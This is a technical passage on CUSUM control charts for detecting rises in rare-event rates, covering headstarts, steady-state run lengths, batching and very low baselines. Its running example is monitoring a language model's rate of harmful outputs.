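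The steady-state average run length has two versions, conditional and cyclical. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) traces these names to Crosier in 1986. The conditional version considers only histories with no false alarm so far, while the cyclical version assumes that the operator restarts the chart after each false alarm. Saccucci and colleagues use the cyclical version, agreeing with an earlier writer that it is closer to how people use control charts. According to *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021), the expected delay given no false alarm settles quickly to its long-run value for most conventional charts, so reaching steady state need not take years.

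Saccucci and colleagues computed the following values for h = 320/61 and k = 1/61:

| Situation | Mean run length at 1% | Mean delay at 2.5% | Mean delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart starts at zero | 29,248.55 | 527 | 66 |
| Chart starts at 60/61 (geometric chart at zero) | 29,148.55 | 487 | 56 |
| Chart starts halfway to the threshold | 27,880 | 335 | 36 |
| Chart starts one step below the threshold | 11,864 | 66 | 10 |
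| Steady state, rise at any observation | 28,981 | 488 | 59 |
| Steady state, rise always at an event | 28,419 | 425 | 48 |

Starting the chart halfway to its signal threshold shortens the delay by 36% and the in-control ARL by only 5%. Lucas and Crosier proposed such headstarts in 1982 for processes that may already be faulty when monitoring begins, or still faulty after an attempted repair. Saccucci and colleagues recommend the halfway value and report that DuPont, the chemical company, almost always used it in a system that ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs daily.

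The 5% loss is an average, and almost all of it occurs early in the run. Polunchenko's relation between the chart and a single test implies that a chart started halfway to the threshold has about a 6% chance of giving a false alarm before it first reaches zero. If it starts one step below the threshold, the chance is about 60%. The benefit is also temporary, so the delay of 335 does not apply to a rise that comes a year later.

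How much a headstart reduces the in-control ARL also depends heavily on the threshold, h. The geometric chart's hidden headstart of 60/61 reduces the ARL by 0.3% when h is 320/61, but by 31%, from 321 observations to 221, when h is 1 and k is the same.

The last two rows of the table differ only in when the rate rises. The random-shift model lets the rate change at any observation, while the fixed-shift model has it change only at an event. Under the fixed-shift model, that event has just raised the chart's statistic, so the delay is 13% shorter. The fixed-shift model is convenient for simulating whole gaps between events, but Saccucci and colleagues consider the random-shift model more generally applicable. The random-shift model also suits the language model better, since there is no reason for a software update to coincide with a harmful output.

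The distinction explains how the steady-state delay can exceed the longest delay from any plotted value. If every observation after the change is an event, the geometric chart needs five observations to signal from zero and at most five from any other plotted value. Its steady-state delay under a random shift is 5.2 because, after a long stretch without events, the first event only brings the chart back to zero, and five more must follow.

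### The dispute over the geometric CUSUM

Despite their own equivalence proof, Chang and Gan concluded in *Cumulative Sum Charts for High Yield Processes* (2001) that the geometric chart was the most sensitive of those they compared, except for very large rises. They repeated the conclusion in 2007, with an example in which the rate rose from 3 to 18 per 10,000. They set the geometric and Bernoulli charts to an in-control ARL of about 30,000 and started both at zero. The geometric chart took 1,018 observations to detect the rise and the Bernoulli chart 1,514, so the geometric chart appeared to need about a third fewer observations.

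Saccucci and colleagues recomputed both charts in Bernoulli form, with and without the headstart. Both have k = 1/1195.

| Threshold | In-control ARL from zero | In-control ARL with headstart | Delay from zero | Delay with headstart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2087/1195 | 33,354 | 30,021 | 1,574 | 1,018 |
| 2021/1195 | 30,001 | 26,668 | 1,514 | 958 |

Chang and Gan's geometric chart is the first row with the headstart, and their Bernoulli chart is the second row without it. The headstart shortens the ARL by exactly one average wait for an event, which is 3,333 observations at the baseline rate and 556 at the raised rate. The geometric chart therefore needed a higher threshold to reach an in-control ARL of 30,000. Once both charts have returned to zero, the geometric chart, supposedly the faster one, is about 4% slower (1,574 observations against 1,514) and gives fewer false alarms.

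Szarka had explored the equivalence in a dissertation, *Surveillance of Negative Binomial and Bernoulli Processes*, and in 2012 he and Woodall identified the built-in headstart as the reason for the geometric chart's good zero-state results. They also argued, without numerical evidence, that the two charts must have the same steady-state properties. Their simulated delays agree with the exact ones. For the in-control ARL, however, they printed 29,201.6 for three quantities whose exact values are 29,149 from zero, 28,980 in steady state with a random shift and 28,419 with a fixed shift. The largest discrepancy is 26 standard errors of the simulation but under 3% of the ARL, so it would hardly affect the design of a chart.

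Chang and Gan's 2007 paper also reported an advantage for the geometric chart in steady state, which the headstart could not explain. For one geometric chart, the paper's simulation gave a delay of 1,331 observations, but the exact value is 1,439, and a new simulation by Saccucci and colleagues gave 1,440. Chang and Gan's simulated delay for the competing Bernoulli chart, 1,434, was correct, so the geometric chart's apparent 7% lead was entirely due to the simulation error.

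Saccucci and colleagues recommend setting charts to the same steady-state in-control ARL before comparing their steady-state delays. They complain that journals have often accepted comparisons that fall short of this standard, and that engineers have received misleading advice as a result. In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) tested the Sets method using steady-state ARLs, which almost no earlier comparisons had used.

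A hidden headstart has also made the synthetic chart look better than it is. This chart raises an alarm when two extreme points fall close together, and it conventionally starts as though an extreme point had just occurred. *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (2021) finds that without this headstart the chart's zero-state and steady-state ARLs are nearly equal, so the simpler zero-state figure is enough for such charts. The gap is larger for the Bernoulli CUSUM in the first table, whose ARL is 527 observations from zero and 488 in steady state.

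Charts that count the observations up to the r-th event, and raise an alarm if the count is too low, have the same feature. If an event-free stretch longer than the limit comes just before the rise, the first r events only reset the chart, and the alarm takes another r events. Saccucci and colleagues point out that this roughly doubles the delay, and say they have never seen published worst-case figures.

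Even a properly matched comparison applies only to the sizes of rise that the analyst tested. *Effect of the measurement errors on one-sided Synthetic-RZ control charts* (2026) warns that a chart designed for one exact shift can be poorly tuned when the real size is unknown, so it also uses an expected ARL, averaged over a range of shifts. That average depends on how likely the analyst thinks each size of rise is, so two analysts with different expectations could rank the same charts differently.

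## Charting every observation or counting by batch

Many organisations have only totals for each period. For example, a factory might log accidents by month, and a team that checks a language model's outputs might report one count a day. A CUSUM also works on totals, but it may signal later than a chart updated after every observation. The extra delay depends mainly on how long each batch lasts compared with the time detection would take without batching.

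### The Poisson CUSUM

Suppose the count in each period has a Poisson distribution, with mean μ0 at the baseline rate and μ1 after the rise. A count of x adds x × ln(μ1/μ0) − (μ1 − μ0) to the log-likelihood score. Dividing by ln(μ1/μ0), so that each event is again worth 1, gives

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + count_t − k), with k = (μ1 − μ0) / ln(μ1/μ0)

and an alarm when C_t reaches h. J. M. Lucas set out the design of this chart in 1985, and Knoth, in *pois.cusum.arl*, part of a package for the statistical language R, still follows his algorithm for the average run length.

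An example in R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* calculates a chart's settings from its target run lengths. Events average 0.52 per period, and the targets are an average of 500 periods between false alarms and a detection delay of 7 periods. The resulting reference value is k = 0.948 and the alarm threshold is h = 3.832, which suit a rise to 1.56 events per period, about three times the baseline. Because the chart moves in steps, the program meets the target of 500 by raising an alarm with probability 0.12 when the chart lands exactly on h.

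The number of events in a batch of n yes/no observations is strictly binomial. The binomial CUSUM adds this count and subtracts n × k, where k is the reference value of the Bernoulli chart. Over a whole batch it therefore moves by the same amount as the Bernoulli chart, except that it can reset to zero only at the end of the batch. At a baseline rate of 1 in 100,000, the binomial and Poisson CUSUMs are practically identical.

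### When the number of observations varies

Few real streams have equal batches. If period t contains n_t observations, both means are proportional to n_t, and so is the reference value:

k_t = n_t × (p1 − p0) / ln(p1/p0)

To detect a doubling of the language model's rate, k_t is n_t/69,300. Three harmful outputs in a week with 150,000 outputs raise the chart by 0.84, while three in a week with 50,000 raise it by 2.28. Keeping k fixed at its value for an average week of 100,000 outputs would raise the chart by 1.56 in both cases, which is too much for the busy week and too little for the quiet one.

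Each event still adds 1, so the threshold can stay fixed, but the false-alarm rate then depends on the pattern of traffic. With a threshold of 8, the quick-estimate formulas give one false alarm per 100 million outputs if the operator updates the chart at every output. For batches of 69,300, the Markov-chain calculation gives one per 143 million at the same threshold, because the chart misses any peak that subsides before the batch ends. If traffic is growing quickly, a designer would have to simulate the chart on forecast volumes.

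Other charts handle varying exposure. *Surveillance of Poisson and Multinomial Processes* proposes a weighted average that gives less weight to older counts, and compares it with several alternatives.

### Shrinking the batch to nothing

As the periods get shorter, most contain no events and the rest contain one. In the limit, the chart falls steadily at k per unit of time and jumps by 1 at each event. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) extends Moustakides's optimality theorem to continuous time for Lévy processes, a family of random processes with independent increments that includes the Poisson process.

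Like the Bernoulli CUSUM, this chart needs updating only at events. Measured in time instead of events, it becomes the exponential CUSUM, named after the distribution of the waiting times:

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + k − X_i), with k = ln(μ1/μ0) / (μ1 − μ0)

Here μ0 and μ1 are rates per unit of time, X_i is the wait before event i, and k is the reciprocal of the Poisson chart's k for one unit of time. The chart is the continuous-time counterpart of the geometric CUSUM, so a wait shorter than k raises its statistic.

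Bourke gives the example of a machine that normally breaks down every 50 hours, whose engineer wants to know if the breakdown rate has doubled. One of his designs has k = 0.762 and h = 3.5977 when the average time between breakdowns is 1. Multiplying both by 50 gives k = 38 hours and h = 180 hours. A breakdown 20 hours after the last one raises the chart by 18, and a breakdown after 60 hours lowers it by 22. False alarms come every 100 breakdowns on average, or 5,000 hours. If the breakdown rate doubles, the chart takes an average of 12.6 breakdowns, or 315 hours, to detect it.

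The same multiplication works for any rate, so one table covers every baseline. The language model's operator tolerates one false alarm every 1,000 events. At that level, Bourke's table gives an average delay of 23.0 events for a doubling of the rate and 5.5 events for a tenfold rise, or 1.15 million and 55,000 outputs.

Those are steady-state delays for a rise at a random moment. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long wait between events than a short one, so the wait that contains the rise averages 1/μ0 + 1/μ1. If the rate of harmful outputs doubles, that average is 150,000 outputs, compared with 100,000 for an ordinary wait before the rise. The first wait recorded after the rise is therefore usually evidence against a rise. If the rise always came just after an event, the delays would be 21.0 and 4.4 events.

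The exponential CUSUM relies on the waits between events being exponential. Bourke took a design that gives a false alarm every 300 events when they are, and tested it on waits from a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter controls how irregular the waits are and equals 1 in the exponential case. At a shape of 0.8, which produces more very short and very long waits, false alarms came every 98 events. At 1.2, where the waits are more regular, they came every 1,025. The delay in detecting a doubled event rate stayed between 15.8 and 18.3 events. Modest clustering can therefore triple the number of false alarms while making detection only slightly faster.

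### What a batch throws away

Batching has two disadvantages. An alarm can come only at the end of a batch, and the batch total doesn't show the order of events within the batch.

The first disadvantage is a delay of at most one batch. An operator who ran the continuous chart but acted on it only at the end of each batch would respond to a threshold crossing half a batch late on average.

Suppose a batch of 100,000 outputs contains three harmful ones, and both charts start at zero and are tuned to detect a doubling of the rate. If the harmful outputs are numbers 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, the Bernoulli CUSUM peaks at 2.78 and falls to 1.63 by the end of the batch. If they are numbers 85,000, 90,000 and 100,000, it ends at 2.78, because the chart was already at zero during the long clean stretch and could not fall further. A late cluster is better evidence that the rate has just risen, but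 the Poisson CUSUM ends at 1.56 in both cases because it uses only the batch total.

At the end of each batch, the batch chart is never above the continuous chart, and it is lower by at most the k for one batch. This difference can be large for long batches, but the designer can offset part of it by lowering the threshold, because a chart that runs lower gives fewer false alarms.

### The evidence

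Reynolds and Stoumbos concluded in 1999 that the Bernoulli CUSUM was better than grouping observations into samples and running a CUSUM on the samples. Their next paper, *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000), was more favourable to grouping. Its model allowed for periods with no inspection and for a change at any moment, including within a sample. Under this model, the binomial CUSUM, which uses grouped samples, took about as long as the Bernoulli CUSUM to detect small and moderate shifts and was slower only for large ones. Relatively small samples worked best. Both charts also beat the p-chart for large shifts, which surprised Reynolds and Stoumbos because the p-chart usually detects large shifts well.

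(They also took up the question of single observations against samples for the mean and spread of continuous measurements, as Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*. A measurement carries far more information than a yes/no result on a rare event, so results for one don't transfer straightforwardly to the other.)

For a Poisson process, the main comparison is by Schuh, Woodall and Camelio, in *The Effect of Aggregating Data When Monitoring a Poisson Process* (2013). They compared the steady-state performance of a Poisson CUSUM on total counts, for several aggregation periods, with that of a CUSUM on the times between events. They concluded that the harm from aggregation "can be significant", and warned that in public health and safety the resulting delay could lead to unnecessary injuries and deaths. In the dissertation *Occupational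 Safety Surveillance Using a Statistical Monitoring Approach* (2013), Schuh added a case study of accidents at an industrial company and also favoured less aggregation.

The language model's numbers show that these findings are compatible. In the table below, the single-output rows give Bourke's delays converted to outputs. The batch rows are exact or nearly exact calculations for simple designs that meet the operator's tolerance, assuming the rise starts at a random point in a batch.

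| Rise to detect | Chart updated | Mean distance between false alarms | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | at every output | 100 million | 1.15 million |
| Doubling | every 69,300 outputs | 143 million | 1.26 million |
| Doubling | every million outputs | 109 million | 1.6 million |
| Tenfold | at every output | 100 million | 55,000 |
| Tenfold | every 100,000 outputs | 166 million | 108,000 |
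| Tenfold | every million outputs | 139 million | 600,000 |

The false-alarm rates don't match exactly because whole-number counts allow only certain values. (Bourke also started his charts halfway to the threshold, which changes the results by a few per cent at most.) The second row has fewer false alarms than the first, and interpolating in Bourke's table gives a delay of about 1.24 million outputs for a continuous chart with the second row's false-alarm rate. Batches of 69,300 therefore lengthen the delay in detecting a doubling by only 1% or 2%.

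For a tenfold rise, however, batches of 100,000 double the delay, even though they seem short for a model with one harmful output per 100,000. The chart in that row raises the alarm at six harmful outputs in one batch, or five in each of two successive batches. After a tenfold rise, a full batch contains ten on average, so there is usually enough evidence for an alarm well before the batch ends.

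In the last row, the CUSUM no longer accumulates counts across batches and works as a simple limit of 19 harmful outputs per batch. It has the same long wait for a batch to fill as the p-chart. About 60 harmful outputs occur before the alarm, compared with 5.5 on the continuous chart.

In all these cases, batching adds about half a batch or less to the delay. This would explain why Reynolds and Stoumbos found little difference for small shifts. A few tens of thousands of extra outputs hardly matter when detection needs more than a million.

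Without changing the design, an operator can avoid much of the waiting by raising the alarm as soon as a batch of fixed size has its 19th harmful output. The count can't fall, so the batch would trigger an alarm at its end anyway, and raising it early creates no extra false alarms. For a tenfold rise and batches of a million, this cuts the average delay from 600,000 outputs to roughly 150,000. But it requires someone to label the outputs as they appear, and an operator with those labels could run the continuous chart instead.

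Fixed batches can also obscure a short rise. Astronomers looking for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant exploding stars, use small satellites to count photons. According to *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022), existing algorithms monitor the counts over a grid of windows of different sizes. With a single window size, background photons would dilute a much shorter burst, and a much longer one would be split between windows.

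### Good reasons to use totals

Zwetsloot and Woodall (2021), in *A Review of Some Sampling and Aggregation Strategies for Basic Statistical Process Monitoring*, describe aggregation over fixed time intervals as very common. Analysts often have no real alternative. Schuh and Canham-Chervak (2014), in *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring*, charted injuries among American soldiers by quarter. The injury rate depends on the soldiers' total time on duty, which changed from quarter to quarter. Exact injury dates would help only partly if the number of people at risk were known only by quarter.

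They nevertheless recommended monthly data, and expected that charting the times between injuries would work even better if near-real-time monitoring became possible. One of their arguments is that 24 monthly points take two years to collect, while 24 quarterly points take six. That gets a chart started sooner, but it doesn't make the baseline more accurate, because two years of data contain about a third as many injuries as six years, regardless of the counting interval.

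Daily cycles in the rate are another reason to count by batch, though cycles in traffic alone do no harm to a chart that counts outputs instead of hours. Suppose people ask the language model riskier questions at night, so that the rate is 1.5 harmful outputs per 100,000 at night and 0.5 by day, with equal traffic. The night rate is above the k of 1.44 per 100,000 for detecting a doubling, so the continuous chart tends to climb every night and fall every morning. Daily totals average out the cycle.

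The alternative is to model the cycle and let k follow the expected rate hour by hour. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020), which uses data from a call centre, notes that the CUSUM remains optimal with seasonality as long as the increments of the count are independent. It loses that optimality if the model gets the time dependence wrong. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, an operator would need a lot of history to estimate a separate rate for each hour of the day, so daily totals may be safer. Weekly cycles would need weekly totals, which would delay detection further.

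Labels can also come late. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compares charts for failures of medical implants. Its Bernoulli CUSUM records whether each implant failed within a year, so it lags a year behind charts that use the failure times as they happen. Updating that chart daily instead of weekly would save a few days out of more than a year. Likewise, if reviewers take two weeks to judge a language model's outputs, the review is the first thing to speed up. Late labels may also arrive out of order, which can affect the continuous chart but not the total for a completed batch.

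Finally, a chart of totals is simpler to run. One person can enter a number each morning, and readers can check the chart by hand. The geometric and exponential forms are nearly as simple when events are rare, but they need the exact number of observations or the exact time between events.

### How long a batch can be

Batching adds about half a batch to the detection delay, so the operator should estimate the delay of a chart that plots every observation and choose batches that are short relative to it. Batches one-fifth as long as that delay lengthen it by about 10% at most. Large rises take the least time to detect, so the limit on batch size should come from the largest rise for which speed matters. For the language model, the limit is 230,000 outputs if only a doubling matters, but 11,000 if the operator also wants to catch a tenfold rise promptly.

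The detection delay in days depends on the traffic. At a million outputs a day, a continuous chart detects a tenfold rise in about 1.3 hours on average, while a chart of daily totals takes about 14 hours. At 2,000 outputs a day, the continuous chart takes about four weeks, and switching to daily totals would add only half a day. Weekly totals would add about three and a half days. An operator who charts totals should still store the position of every harmful output in the stream, because switching to a continuous chart later or working out when a rise began requires that order.

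## What changes when the baseline rate is very low

A CUSUM needs about the same number of events to detect a doubling of the rate whether the baseline is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but at the lower baseline those events take a hundred times as long to accumulate. This wait causes most of the long delays in the language model's case, and a better chart cannot remove it.

### Why the number of events stays the same

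Take a Bernoulli CUSUM with a fixed rate ratio R and a fixed threshold h, and let the baseline rate p0 shrink. Between two events the chart falls by k for each observation. At low rates k is close to p0 × (R − 1)/ln(R), so over a gap of g observations

fall between events ≈ (g × p0) × (R − 1)/ln(R)

The gap g between events affects the chart only through g × p0, the number of events expected in that gap at the baseline rate. As p0 shrinks, the distribution of g × p0 approaches an exponential with a mean of 1 in control and 1/R after the rate rises by a factor of R. Each event still adds 1, the chart still resets at zero, and the alarm still comes at h, so in the limit the chart's behaviour does not depend on p0. Run lengths therefore approach constants when measured in expected baseline events and grow as 1/p0 when measured in observations.

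The chart with h = 320/61, designed to detect a rise to 2.5 times the baseline rate, shows how quickly this happens. The first row below gives the exact values from Saccucci and colleagues, and the other rows apply the same h and R to lower baseline rates.

| Baseline rate | Mean distance between false alarms | The same in expected baseline events | Mean delay after the rise | Events during the delay |
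|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29,249 | 292 | 527 | 13.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 275,000 | 275 | 5,240 | 13.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27.3 million | 273 | 523,000 | 13.1 |

When the baseline rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the detection delay counted in events hardly changes. The in-control run length, also counted in events, drops by 6% or 7% because the threshold becomes slightly easier to reach. At 1 in 100, an observation that contains an event also subtracts k, so the chart rises by only 60/61. At 1 in 100,000, this subtraction is negligible.

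The same is true of charts that count the observations needed to collect several events. In *Negative Binomial charts for monitoring high-quality processes*, Albers finds that for baseline rates p up to 1 in 100, the control limits depend on the number of observations times p, and hardly at all on p itself.

The evidence carried by each event does not depend on p0 either. At the raised rate, an event and the clean observations before it add, on average,

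ln(R) − (1 − 1/R)

to the log-likelihood score. This is 0.07 for a rise of half, 0.19 for a doubling and 1.40 for a tenfold rise. An event in a tenfold rise is therefore worth about seven events in a doubling, at any baseline.

An ARL in observations is hard to interpret without the baseline rate. Chang and Gan's Bernoulli chart for a baseline of 3 in 10,000 and the chart in the table above both have in-control ARLs of about 30,000 observations, but the first gives a false alarm on average every 9 expected baseline events and the second every 292. The first chart also detects the rise it was designed for after fewer than three events on average, compared with 13 for the second, partly because that rise is larger (sixfold) and partly because the chart gives more false alarms per baseline event.

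An operator who fixes the false-alarm tolerance in outputs unintentionally accepts more false alarms per event as the baseline falls. Suppose the tolerance is one false alarm per 100 million outputs. That is one per 1,000 expected baseline events when the baseline is 1 in 100,000, but one per 100 when it is 1 in a million. In Bourke's table, the delay in detecting a doubling is 23.0 events at the first tolerance and 12.6 at the second. The delay in outputs still rises from 1.15 million to 6.3 million, because each event takes ten times as long to arrive.

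### Delays for the running example

The diffusion formulas give the following chart settings and detection delays for the language model, assuming one false alarm per 100 million outputs and a chart at zero when the rate rises. The last column lists Bourke's steady-state delays for comparison.

| Rate ratio | Threshold h | Mean delay in outputs | Mean delay in events | Bourke's delay in events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
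| 1.5 | 11.0 | 3.3 million | 50 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.2 million | 25 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 170,000 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 56,000 | 6 | 5.5 |

Bourke's figures are mostly a little lower because a chart that has been running for a long time is often above zero when the rate rises. Dividing the table's delays in outputs by 100,000 × p0 gives the delays for any other low baseline rate p0, provided the tolerance stays at 1,000 expected baseline events. At a baseline of 1 in 10,000, a doubling takes about 120,000 outputs to detect.

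The diffusion approximation is least accurate for large rises in the rate, because a chart designed to detect a large rise reaches its threshold in a few big jumps. For a doubling of the rate, the formula is within 1% of the exact value. For a tenfold rise, the formula gives a delay of 55,700 outputs and the exact delay is 56,800, an error of 2%.

The formula becomes inaccurate for a hundredfold rise. It gives a threshold of 2.15 and an average of 2.9 events to detection, but a chart starting from zero needs at least three events to reach 2.15. False alarms at that threshold would come once every 1,300 expected baseline events, rather than the intended 1,000. A threshold just above 2 would be enough for the 1,000 target and would detect the rise after slightly more than three events on average.

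### Rules that need only a few events

Since only events raise the chart, a low threshold amounts to a simple counting rule. With h = 1 and k = 1/m, the chart signals when two events fall within m consecutive observations. Crowder's *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM* presents designs of this type, which signal after two, three or four failures in a moving window.

The two-in-25 calculation extends to any m. The chance that an event comes soon enough after the previous one becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(m−1), so the ARL from zero is

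(1/p) × (1 + 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(m−1)))

At p = 0.01 and m = 61 this gives 320.83 observations, which again matches the exact value from Saccucci and colleagues.

For the language model, a window of 101 outputs gives one false alarm per 100.1 million outputs. This is the same crude gap rule, which takes 25 million outputs to detect a doubling of the rate. A rule based on two events must require them to be extremely close together, because moderately close pairs are common at the baseline rate.

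Albers relaxes this by waiting for more events. The chart counts observations until the r-th event, signals if the count is at or below a limit, and otherwise restarts from zero. For one false alarm per 1,000 events, his limits for r from 1 to 5 are the numbers of observations in which 0.001, 0.065, 0.281, 0.631 and 1.08 events are expected at the baseline rate. The table converts these limits to numbers of outputs and adds the delays, assuming a new count begins just as the rate rises.

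| Events per count | Alarm if they arrive within | Events to detect a doubling | Events to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 outputs | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 6,500 outputs | 260 | 15 |
| 3 | 28,100 outputs | 154 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 63,100 outputs | 102 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 108,000 outputs | 74 | 5.1 |

When the rate doubles, each extra event in the count helps. For a tenfold rise, the best count is four, which fits Albers's finding that larger rises call for a smaller count. He suggests counts of three to five as a reasonable compromise in practice, since people may be reluctant to wait for a long count to finish.

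The 4.6 events in the last column are fewer than the CUSUM's 5.5 only because the calculation assumes that a new count begins when the rate rises. A real rise would usually come partway through a count that has already gone on too long to trigger an alarm. Finishing that count takes another two or three events on average, which brings the delay to about seven. For a doubling of the rate, the CUSUM's delay is 25 events, compared with 74 for r = 5, because the CUSUM can combine events over windows of any length.

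### Which false-alarm rates are possible

The in-control ARL can jump as the threshold rises, so a designer may not be able to get exactly one false alarm per 1,000 expected baseline events. The most obvious jump is at a threshold of 1. Below that, every event triggers an alarm, so the ARL is 1 expected baseline event. At a threshold of 1, the ARL jumps to 3 expected baseline events if k is set for a doubling of the rate, or to 5.4 if k is set for a tenfold rise. No threshold gives an ARL between 1 and the higher value, however rare the events are.

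Above 1, the available thresholds are much closer together. When k = 1/m, the chart moves in steps of 1/m, so only multiples of 1/m give distinct thresholds. Rarer events make m larger and the steps smaller, which makes it easier to hit a target ARL. For a baseline of 1 in 100 and a tenfold rise, m is about 25, and one step in the threshold changes the in-control ARL by roughly a tenth. For a doubling of the language model's rate, m is 69,300, and one step changes the ARL by about one part in 100,000.

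In Bourke's tests, rounding also caused smaller errors when the baseline was below about 0.5%. He took settings from his table for the exponential CUSUM, scaled them to geometric charts at various baselines, and rounded both k and h to whole numbers. For a target of one false alarm per 200 events, the result was one per 238 at a baseline of 2% and one per 203 at 0.2%. For a target of one per 300, it was one per 325 at 1% and one per 305 at 0.2%. The errors did not shrink steadily as the baseline fell, because rounding happens to cause little error at some baselines.

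The situation is worse if the designer wants a whole-number threshold, perhaps so that staff can follow the chart easily. These are the in-control ARLs for the language model with k set for a tenfold rise:

| Threshold | Expected baseline events between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | 327 |
| 4 | 3,131 |

The target in-control ARL of 1,000 falls in the wide gap between the ARLs at h = 3 and h = 4. Raising h by 1 requires roughly one more event's worth of evidence, which is ln(R) on the log-likelihood scale. The in-control ARL grows roughly as the exponential of the threshold on that scale, so each increase of 1 in h multiplies the ARL by about R.

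Small changes in h can therefore greatly affect how often false alarms occur. Adding 0.1 to h lengthens the average time between false alarms by about 26% on a chart designed for a tenfold rise, but by about 7% on one designed for a doubling. On the tenfold chart, rounding h down from 3.5 to 3 causes about three times as many false alarms as intended. Crowder warns that his tables of median run lengths are sensitive to small changes in both h and k.

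Adjusting k can bring the in-control ARL to the desired value. With h held at 3, lowering m from about 25,600 to about 17,700 outputs makes the chart fall faster between events and raises the in-control ARL to 1,000 expected baseline events. The chart then signals after four harmful outputs within 17,700 or five within about 35,300. This k is the standard choice for a seventeenfold rise, so it is not ideal for a tenfold one, but the average delay for a tenfold rise is only slightly longer, at about 60,000 outputs compared with 56,800 when the designer tunes h instead.

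Another solution is to decide at random whether to signal when the chart lands exactly on its limit, as the R program for the Poisson CUSUM does. *Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) uses the same method for charts based on the longest run or the largest cluster of events, both of which take only whole-number values.

Suppose the baseline rate is 1 event per 1,000 observations and the chart signals after two events close together. If the two events must be consecutive observations, the in-control ARL, measured in expected baseline events, is 1,001. If the chart also signals when one event-free observation separates them, the ARL falls to 501. To get an ARL of 750, the designer can have the chart always signal for consecutive events and signal with probability one third when one event-free observation separates them.

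That meets the target exactly on average, but two sites with identical records could get different results, which would be hard to explain to anyone affected by the decision. Adjusting k or h is preferable where the steps are fine enough. At 1 in 100,000 they nearly always are, and the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 would rarely matter to a designer.

### No alarm before the events

Every alarm has to wait for an event, because clean observations never raise the chart. From zero, a chart with a small k needs more than h events. The language model's charts therefore need at least 12 harmful outputs for a rise of half, eight for a doubling, five for a fivefold rise and four for a tenfold one. (A headstart or an earlier run of events can reduce these numbers.)

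A chart that is at zero when the rate doubles needs at least eight harmful outputs to raise the alarm, which limits how soon the alarm can come. In the first 200,000 outputs after the doubling, the expected number of harmful ones is four, and the chance of eight or more is about 5%. The chart therefore has at most about a 5% chance of raising the alarm in that time.

More sophisticated mathematics would not shorten the worst-case wait, because the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* also notes. A rule could signal after fewer events, but only if they came much closer together. A two-event rule would need both events to fall within 101 outputs, which is likely only after a very large rise in the rate. If the rate rose a thousandfold, to 1 in 100, this rule would take about 260 outputs on average to signal.

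Steiner and MacKay (2004), in *Effective Monitoring of Processes with Parts Per Million Defective*, go further and conclude that charts based on counts of defects, or on the gaps between them, are infeasible at such rates. One of their examples is a process with 5 defects per million units whose rate rises a hundredfold. According to published results they cite, a chart of the gaps between defects would take about 169 defects to notice. At 500 defects per million that is some 338,000 units. (They print 377,700, apparently a slip in the multiplication.)

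This example overstates the difficulty. The poor result seems to come from judging each gap separately, much like the crude gap rule. A CUSUM designed for a hundredfold rise, with one false alarm per 1,000 expected baseline events, needs about three defects on average to detect it, or roughly 6,000 units. Steiner and MacKay say that a chart with memory would do only "somewhat" better for small shifts and would still need a reliable baseline. The second objection is serious, because estimating a baseline of 5 per million requires a huge number of past units. When the baseline is known, large rises are not hard to detect even at these rates, but small ones are still hard because detecting a 50% rise takes about 50 events.

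When an event is rare, a yes/no result for each unit carries very little information, so the best improvement may be to record something more informative. If a defect means that some measurement is out of bounds, a factory can chart the measurement itself. It can also set artificially narrow limits, so that it also counts units that are close to failing.

The second approach could detect a rise much sooner. Suppose a language model's checker also marked near misses, which normally occur once in 1,000 outputs, and suppose their rate doubled whenever the rate of harmful outputs did. By the scaling result, a chart of near misses with the same tolerance per expected event would detect the doubling after about 12,000 outputs instead of 1.2 million. But this chart would miss a change that produced more harmful outputs without more near misses, so an operator would need evidence that the two rates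 rise together.

### When one event should prompt a review

Raising an alarm at every harmful output would, like the p-chart, cause a thousand times as many false alarms as the operator tolerates. A single harmful output is weak evidence that the rate has risen. If the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate is already ten times its baseline, and the next output is harmful, the odds are multiplied by ten, but the chance rises to only about 9%.

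A single event is reasonable grounds for an alarm when the operator expects none during the whole period of use. Suppose a much more serious kind of output has a baseline rate of 1 in a billion, and the model will produce 10 million outputs before it is replaced. If the rate stays at the baseline, the chance of seeing even one such output is about 1%, so raising the alarm at the first one carries only that risk of a false alarm over the model's life. Waiting for a second would lose most of the chart's benefit. The weak point is the baseline, since nobody could have measured a rate of 1 in a billion directly.

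The other reason to review a single event is that one harmful output can do serious damage or reveal a fault that the operator can fix. This makes a review worthwhile even when the rate is at its baseline. At that rate, the language model's operator would review 1,000 harmful outputs for every 100 million outputs produced. Whether that is practical depends on the resources each review takes and the harm a repeat would do. An operator can review individual events to find out what went wrong while also using the CUSUM to detect whether such events have become more common.

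Steiner and MacKay report that manufacturers typically respond to a very rare defect with a full post-mortem. They consider this flawed unless someone compares the post-mortems to look for what the defects have in common. Comparing twenty-five cases may reveal a cause that looks incidental in any one of them.

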